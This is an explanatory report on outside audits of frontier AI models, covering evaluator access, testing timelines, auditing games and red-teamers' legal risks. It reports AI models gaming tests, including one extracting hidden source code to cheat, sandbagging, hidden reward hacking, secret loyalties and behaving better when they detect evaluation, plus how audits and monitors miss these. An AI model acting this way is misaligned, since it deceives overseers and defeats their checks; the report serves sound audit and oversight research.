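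Retraining tests whether an ability is absent or suppressed. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on examples of the forbidden task and checks whether the ability appears. The test matters most when customers can retrain the model or when the developer publishes the weights.

Evaluators can use information about the training data to decide what to test. If the developer removed virology papers in English but missed many in another language, for example, they can concentrate on questions in that language. They can use details of the safeguards in a similar way. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI showed the UK's AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers partly on their answers to a survey.

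Internal test results let an evaluator compare findings with the developer's and spot poor methods. They can also help when the evaluator's own measurement fails. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, relying on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on trusting scores from the company under test.

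More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. An evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities needs fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But internal reports do not help an evaluator who has no time to read them, and a backdoor may remain almost impossible to find from outputs alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

### What time buys

In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run public benchmarks, reuse their existing tests and do some basic red-teaming. Charnock and colleagues argue that this finds obvious weaknesses and gives only a rough idea of what a model can do. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the specific model and build the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. They can also investigate whether a score of zero was caused by a broken tool or a badly worded instruction, which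 they might otherwise report as a false negative, and rerun tests to check whether a surprising result was luck.

Apollo Research ran into this limit with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. The dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled from public documents with an AI model's help and then spot-checked.

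The table combines that list with findings from Charnock and colleagues and from the Future of Life Institute. CAISI is the US government's testing body.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute | Less than a week each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK's AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
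| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | The evaluator with the longest access | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | The evaluator with the longest access | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 |

All of these are shorter than the 20 working days (four weeks) that AL1 requires. An evaluation could meet AL1's conditions for model access but not its condition for time, and this seems to have been common. Evaluators of GPT-5.5, for instance, had a helpful-only version and could see the chain of thought.

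The time outside evaluators had with models did not clearly increase between 2025 and 2026. In an earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute, the longest access was two to three weeks for GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 but did not name the evaluators, so outsiders cannot confirm the figure.

These figures cover only developers that disclose something. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark, the Future of Life Institute lists outside evaluators but no testing period. It found no public mention of outside testing before release for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, and the Chinese developer Z.ai said it had commissioned none. Even a published testing period can overstate the time available for testing, because an evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch may have to deliver results after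 four days.

The timing of a test matters as well as its length. OpenAI's outside evaluators finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after the company had put the model into broad internal use, so their tests came too late to warn of dangers inside the company. Meta's evaluators finished before internal use of Muse Spark began.

Longer testing windows have drawbacks. Developers need staff to support the evaluators, and the release may be delayed. The model may also change so much over four weeks that the evaluator tests a version the public never receives. Evaluators can test early and then recheck the final version, but the recheck also takes time. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. The UK's institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken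 state of government evals* (2026).

### What developers risk

Developers have several reasons to limit access. Evaluators might leak trade secrets, such as how a company selects its training data. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and internal activity and gradients can help an attacker reconstruct some of the weights. Someone with a helpful-only version could use it to plan a real cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators' access also takes up staff time, and the staff may have no experience of doing it.

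Charnock and colleagues also list damage to a developer's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public. That harm to the company is real, but it is a poor reason to restrict an audit, since the purpose of an audit is to find such behaviour.

Hurel and colleagues tried to identify which risks each kind of access creates. Their report, supported by Google, draws on 39 experts, most of whom took part in workshops in late 2025. They rate a risk high if the access is a main route to the harm, medium if it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of their matrix, with a dash where they saw no applicable risk.

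| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Read weights and internal activity | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Change weights or safety controls | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
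| See internal test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even the ability to send prompts has one high risk rating, so a developer cannot remove the danger by restricting everyone to black-box access. Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change the model the most dangerous. This seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues, who think AL2, which includes retraining, is unlikely to create significant security risks. Much of the disagreement arises because Hurel and colleagues group retraining with direct changes to the weights and safety controls. An evaluator who retrains a separate copy through the developer's interface cannot alter the model that the public uses, though someone could still use the copy to do harm.

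The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents they cite did not involve an outside evaluator. The closest case is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Evaluators who use a model only through an API never hold its weights, so they could not cause the same leak.

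### The ordinary safeguards

Most of the proposed protections come from cybersecurity and inspections in other industries. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site. It can give each evaluator only the access their task requires, record what they do, and set accounts to expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues add hardware security keys, background checks, and a review of the evaluator's own security before work starts. Contracts can forbid evaluators to train a rival model on the outputs, and require them to delete data afterwards and report any breach. For the most sensitive material, developers could use reading rooms or secure enclaves (sealed computing environments). A single liaison officer and standard terms would save staff time on both sides.

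Evaluators also need to protect their prompts, because a developer that keeps them could train its next model on them and spoil the test. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it neither logs nor retains evaluators' inputs and outputs unless the two sides agree to share them. OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible. Anthropic required every user of Claude Fable 5 to accept 30 days' storage, and some evaluators withheld their private test questions in response.

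Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the risks, partly because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. That is weak support for deeper access, since a company may accept a week of black-box testing and still have good reason to refuse white-box testing. Their stronger argument is that other industries handle comparable secrets with the same precautions.

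Developers can also reduce access after an incident. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. Anthropic had earlier paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident. It said that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed. eWeek could not say why the company treated the two models differently.

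### Apollo Research's case for going deeper

The strongest recent argument for deeper access is based on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written in May with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in the test and badly afterwards. More black-box testing would not solve this, because the model could recognise those tests too.

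Apollo has evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In a project with OpenAI, it edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model during tests for covert misbehaviour. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Together, these results make a causal effect likely. They do not show how often o3 misbehaves for ordinary users, who rarely present it with situations designed to elicit covert actions.

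Reading a model's chain of thought catches only part of its awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model expressed suspicion of being tested 0.8% of the time, while probes of its internal activity found unspoken signs of that suspicion 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. An evaluator with only black-box access cannot probe or suppress a model's internal activity.

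Apollo Research asks developers to give outside evaluators, at a minimum, the model's raw chain of thought and internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and the ability to retrain the model. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to that of internal testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. For example, if a company's own testers can suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too.

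Apollo's business is testing models, and it would benefit from these changes, but its request for parity is hard to dismiss because much of its evidence comes from a developer's own research. Anthropic evidently thought the extra access worth using. The practical objections are harder to answer. Apollo suggests isolated testing environments but leaves the technical details to future research, so it does not show that a developer could provide such environments quickly or for several evaluators at once.

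METR reached a similar view from its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and shared the incidents. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish the two, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

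## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

At the start of 2024, outside testers of the leading AI models could mostly just send prompts and read the answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that this "black-box" access was too little for a rigorous audit. Researchers have since tested the claim by planting faults in models and seeing which auditors can find them. Access to training data and the ability to retrain a model have proved valuable in these experiments. Access to a model's internal activity has helped less consistently, and some black-box tools have outperformed tools that rely on it.

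### The argument in 2024

Casper and colleagues noted that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they rely on guesses about which prompts matter and tend to miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. The choice of prompts can also mislead testers. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the fault. Asking a language model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often do not match how it reached the answer.

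Some of the best attacks on closed models came from white-box work on open ones. Attackers used full access to an open model to construct prompts that defeated its safeguards, and the same prompts then worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Full access also helps an auditor argue that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for flattery. With full access, the auditor can also test whether classifiers can predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If none can, the auditor has better evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics. Information about training can also help the auditor choose what to test. For example, if the company used the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor can test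 the model for that group's biases.

Casper and colleagues drew much of their evidence on attacks from image recognition, where an attacker can use gradients to change each pixel slightly. Text consists of separate tokens, which makes gradient-based attacks harder, and they acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive. They also described the methods for interpreting internal activity as imperfect. Their evidence showed that more access allows more techniques, but not how often auditors with those techniques find faults that others miss.

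Companies had argued the opposite. While lobbying over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. Later in 2024, Cen and Alur took a middle position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. They did not settle which audits need more.

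Rare triggers are the clearest case for more access. By the 3/*n* rule used for the homework chatbot, an auditor who draws prompts at random needs about three million for a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that one prompt in a million sets off. A good red-teamer may do better by choosing prompts deliberately. But *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that, under common cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key could build a model whose hidden behaviour no evaluator without the key could detect in any feasible time. This proof is not evidence that any developer has built such a model.

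### Auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team searches for it. Because the organisers know what the fault is, they can tell whether the audit succeeded, which is rarely possible with a real product.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these games in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that guides training, a fault known as reward hacking, and also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

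One method that could recover the objective used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to name. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. The comparison between teams supports deeper access, but only one team was limited to the API, and it might have been unlucky or less skilled. Weights and training data were provided together, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

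A harder game produced a less encouraging result for white-box methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, studied sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people produced five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

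A blue team, also of three or four people, then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes on the models' internal activity, but could not retrain the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three decoys. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but the decoys' odd behavior caused false alarms.

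In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct example from the test restored every sandbagger's full ability. However, it sometimes also improved the decoys, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Retraining may be enough to show an auditor what a model can do, since the retrained model displays the hidden ability whatever the reason it was hidden, but establishing whether the model was concealing something takes more evidence. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons. They also had only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one blue team, which is not enough to estimate how reliable any method is.

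### When black-box tools did better

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues addressed this in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* by using AI agents as the auditors, including on the model from the auditing game by Marks and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of target models, which made it possible to compare tools on the same models.

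Researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The researchers instilled each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

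The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

The most useful tools changed how the agent prompted the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of an answer and the model continues. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In some runs, a helper model generated many different prompts for these tools and returned all the results.

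| Tools available to the agent | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these tools, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and a white-box method that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

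White-box tools helped with some targets. Among models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. Among models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Pushing a model towards honesty was a particular problem because the model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

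The agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoders, which revealed features related to AI governance. It found the bias in 15 runs when using prefilling with a helper model. No white-box tool helped it find the bias towards Anthropic's researchers. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, exposed that bias because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

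These results weaken the claim that an audit always needs white-box access, but they do not show that access to the public version of a product is enough. An ordinary chat window offers none of the three tools that worked best. The results also depend on the agent's skill. When it examined a model that cheated on programming tests, the agent received features clearly related to programming competitions but still asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have made good use of the same evidence.

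The hardest targets were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The target models may still be unusually easy to audit, because narrow retraining tends to leave a compact trace in the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses this trace by comparing a retrained model's weights with the original's and isolating the main direction of change. An auditor would need both sets of weights to do the same with a closed model.

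### A fault that showed up in the training data

Lamerton and Roger tried to find a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. When the user held such views, the models encouraged these acts in about 70% of test conversations. They almost never did so when the user didn't hold such views or when the conversation concerned a different politician.

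The researchers then tried five fixed black-box techniques while varying how much the auditor knew. Every technique failed on every model when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, and again when the auditor also knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result for any technique was 17%. Each figure is based on only 30 answers, but the failures were consistent across techniques and models. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also could not reliably distinguish the altered models from normal ones without the name. Even when it was given both the name and the trigger, the results were hard to interpret, because unaltered models sometimes gave loyal-looking answers too. The smallest unaltered model did so in 70% of its audits, compared with 40% for its altered version.

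The loyalty was detectable in the training data. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything concerning. It identified harmful examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms as the proportion fell.

This is good evidence for the part of the 2024 argument about training information. It does not test white-box access, because Lamerton and Roger used no internal methods. Sampling would work less well on a larger and cleaner dataset. If one training example in 100,000 were harmful, a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.1% chance of including one. An auditor would have to scan far more of the data or know what to search for.

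### Varying access, data and computing power together

The games compare a few fixed sets of tools. In a study published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues instead asked how much of one resource an auditor can trade for another. Cen, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the 2024 paper that argued for black-box access as a minimum.

The method starts with a question whose answer the researchers already know, such as which of a model's replies are lies. They train a small neural network, here called a detector, to answer it from whatever an auditor could obtain. They then vary three resources:

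- Access starts with the model's final output. It then adds the model's numerical confidence, followed by its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.
- Data is the number of queries to the model, or of transcripts from it.
- Computing power is the size of the detector, measured by its number of adjustable values, or parameters. It excludes the cost of running the model under audit.

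For every combination of the three, they train detectors and record how well they perform. A level curve then joins the combinations that perform equally well, like a contour line on a map. If a level curve passes through both "little access, many queries" and "more access, few queries", the auditor can exchange one for the other. If the curve runs parallel to the axis for queries, more queries make no difference.

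#### Estimating a fairness gap

The first experiment measured the demographic parity gap, the difference between the average decisions a model gives to two groups:

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0] |

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's decision for person *x*, *A* is the person's group, and E is the average. If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the gap is 0.15.

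Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding the gap in some and penalising it in others so that the gaps varied widely. A detector then estimated each classifier's gap using 4 to 100 queries. They scored the detector by its mean absolute error, the average difference between the estimated and true gaps.

With all but the smallest detectors, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger detectors reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's decisions, which a black-box auditor can already see.

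The finding about queries is more useful than the one about computing power, because an auditor can subtract one group's average from another's without a neural network. With 50 queries per group and approval rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is 0.10, and four times as many queries would halve it. The detector in the experiment had to process the details of every query and the distance between every pair of results, which came to 5,450 numbers for 100 queries. Some of the smaller detectors had layers only one or two units wide, so part of the benefit of a larger detector came from the way the experiment presented the data.

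#### Catching a swapped answer

In the second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's answer to a different one, as if a lender reported the decision on another applicant. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they chose a substitute query with similar details, on which the model had similar confidence but made the opposite decision. When they did not match the confidence, detectors could spot the swap almost perfectly from the confidence alone.

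The measure here was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen swapped answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect.

Detectors given only the model's decision scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of training queries. Adding the model's confidence raised the average score by 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained details of the query that later layers had lost. With all this access, the average was about 0.69, still far from perfect. Training on more than about 100 queries per classifier made little further difference.

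The detector failed at the black-box level when assessing one answer at a time from a classifier it had never encountered before, so this finding may not apply to an auditor who collects many answers from the same model. Such an auditor could look for conflicting decisions on very similar cases, which might catch a developer who swaps answers only occasionally. Serving a different model altogether is a separate kind of deception, with its own detection methods.

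#### Detecting lies by language models

The third experiment used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed an instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally got right.

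The detectors received the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions. The researchers trained them on between 100 and 3,000 transcripts and tested them on statements that were not in the training data. The table gives the largest detector's AUROC, averaged across the four models.

| Training transcripts | Reply text only | Text and word probabilities | Also the hidden layer nearest the output | Also five deeper layers |
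|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| 560 | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| 1,800 | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.978 | 0.991 |
| 3,000 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

Most of the benefit of internal access came from a single layer, so a developer that gave an auditor access to that layer would provide nearly all the help that the deeper layers could offer on this task. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the neural networks in almost every case.

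### What can replace access

The lie detector scored 0.847 with 560 transcripts and word probabilities. Without the probabilities, it needed 1,800 transcripts to reach 0.850, roughly three times as many. If a developer refuses to reveal word probabilities, an auditor could reasonably ask for three times as many queries instead.

More transcripts did not make up for the loss of the hidden layer. The average score was 0.924 with that layer and 100 transcripts, but 0.904 with 3,000 transcripts and the word probabilities instead of the layer. A larger collection might eventually close the gap, because the later transcripts mostly repeated the dataset's fewer than 500 distinct statements. In the swapped-answer experiment, by contrast, the black-box score stayed at chance as the number of queries per classifier rose from one to 1,400.

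Whether more data can make up for less access also depends on the model. For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave a score of 0.856, slightly better than the 0.849 from 100 transcripts with the hidden layer, so ten times as much data could replace the layer. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with the hidden layer gave 0.983, and the best score without it was 0.884. A rule based on tests of Mistral would leave an auditor of Qwen with far too little access.

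Controlling the test cases can also reduce the number an auditor needs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies how an auditor can check a developer's statistical claim about a model. To detect a discrepancy of size *g* by drawing fresh cases from a real population, the auditor needs a number of cases proportional to 1/*g*². If a program generates the cases and the auditor can choose its random inputs, the number of calls to the program is proportional to 1/*g*. Ignoring constants, detecting a discrepancy of one percentage point would take 100 calls instead of 10,000 cases. This method requires no access to the model's internal activity, but it works only where a program can generate suitable cases, so it does not apply when the cases are real patients or job applicants.

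### How far the exchange rates hold

An auditor of a real system seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to look for. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the detectors on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, in which a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately chose the wrong option, or gave a false description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

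More access or data sometimes made the detectors less accurate. On the deliberately wrong options, Llama's detectors scored 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. Training on more transcripts also slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie whenever a detector used hidden layers. The detectors had probably learned details specific to the first kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor who finds no lies with such a detector has learned little about kinds of lying the detector was not trained on.

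The scores are also lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might exist. This matters most for the lie detector that received only text, which worked from a compressed count of the words in the question and reply and could not look anything up. Since the lies were wrong answers to simple factual questions, a person with black-box access and an encyclopaedia could have caught nearly all of them. The experiment is more informative about lies that nobody can check against the facts, such as a false denial of knowledge, but the detectors did poorly on those.

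The fairness and swapped-answer experiments used classifiers with five inputs and a few dozen internal units, so their exact figures are unlikely to apply to a commercial language model. All the auditors were simulated, and unlike a human auditor, they could not notice something odd and change the plan.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together, according to what the audit is meant to find. The evidence broadly supports this. An auditor of discrimination should usually ask for more queries before asking for the weights, while one looking for a hidden loyalty has good reason to ask for the training data. It is harder to say exactly how much of one resource can replace another, because measuring this requires full access to the model and examples whose answers are already known. For a closed model, the developer would normally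 have to make or permit the measurements that determine how much access its auditors need.

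## Researchers without an invitation: permission, data and reporting faults

An auditor who opens a chatbot account without a separate agreement accepts the same terms of service as any other customer. The doctors who tested ChatGPT Health could ask about asthma without breaking any obvious rule, but a red-teamer who tries to defeat a chatbot's safeguards usually breaks the terms and may lose the account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. Outsiders also depend on the developer to act on the faults they report, and have had no right to the records that would show how often those faults affect real users. In the European Union, new rights to some of ChatGPT's data are due to apply by January 2027.

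### What the terms forbid

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibit some form of platform abuse, which often includes breaching a model's guardrails or getting around a ban. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also forbid users to create harmful content on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. A researcher who poses as a teenager and asks for a fasting plan is trying to produce such content, even if only to test whether the chatbot refuses.

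Other clauses restrict research that uses a model as a tool. OpenAI requires its approval for national security work, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to ask for it. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. These clauses affect psychologists and political scientists more than auditors. Google spreads its terms across several documents, which can make it hard to find out which rules apply. A researcher who wants to contest a decision may have to do so in Texas (xAI) or Hangzhou (DeepSeek).

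### Suspended accounts

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) say they know of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, but they describe one case. An artist found that Midjourney, an image generator, had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

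Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that if a user knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read this as a threat against copyright research. The wording covers infringement in general, so it is unclear whether a researcher who generates a copyrighted character as a demonstration would be liable.

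This is limited evidence of how often developers punish research. Reid Southen, the artist, co-wrote the paper. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Their account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such work. It leaves out anyone too worried to begin, so the number of audits the terms have prevented is unknown.

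In October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as @log4j for "cyber abuse", cutting off about $500 in credit. The researcher had been using OpenAI's tools to study the software in a Samsung television, not testing the model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) that OpenAI restored the account eleven days later and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. An OpenAI researcher had already said publicly that such blocks were mostly accidental, because the line between permitted and forbidden work was hard to draw.

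Red-teamers face a greater risk of such a mistake because their messages are meant to resemble an attacker's. Even a temporary ban can ruin a study. For example, an 11-day suspension just before ChatGPT's teen protections launched could have left the Youth AI Safety Institute without much of its "before" data.

Some researchers who take devices apart have switched to models they can run on their own computers, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media. Longpre and colleagues had seen the same tendency among red-teamers, many of whom chose Meta's Llama partly because they could test a downloaded copy without risking an account closure. But auditors can learn little about ChatGPT from testing Llama, because ChatGPT has far more users and different safeguards.

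### Lawsuits and prosecution

Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, so a developer can take legal action as well as close the account. Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access it has granted. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot, since a red-teamer has permission to send prompts and at most misuses that access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its safeguards are such measures.

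OpenAI has made a related argument in court. When *The New York Times* sued it over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

A developer's promise not to sue does not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, testing whether a chatbot gives biased medical advice may not count as security research. Some countries also prohibit generating certain outputs, especially some images and videos, whatever the tester's motive.

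### Two cases from social media

Researchers studying social networks met similar resistance earlier. For New York University's Ad Observatory, volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, arguing that the extension also collected information about people who had not agreed to take part and that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to act. A senior official at the commission publicly rejected that reading of the order. But Facebook could close the accounts without a court's permission, and doing so also cut off the researchers' access to its advertising data.

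In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later tested ChatGPT with invented teenagers. The suit was over the group's reports on hate speech on X. X alleged that the group had broken its contract by collecting posts automatically and had gained improper access to data held by another company. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed the decision.

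A promise not to sue would have saved the Center for Countering Digital Hate the cost of a legal defence, but it would not have helped the researchers at New York University.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbours for researchers, one protecting them from lawsuits and the other from bans. Both would cover research into any undesirable output that a developer's usage policy forbids, whereas the safe harbours of the time mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to someone's account.

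In the legal half, the developer agrees not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. It treats their tests as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit the research. If someone else sues, the developer will say that the researcher acted in good faith. The researcher must test only the systems the rules cover, report faults promptly, avoid harming users or accessing their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

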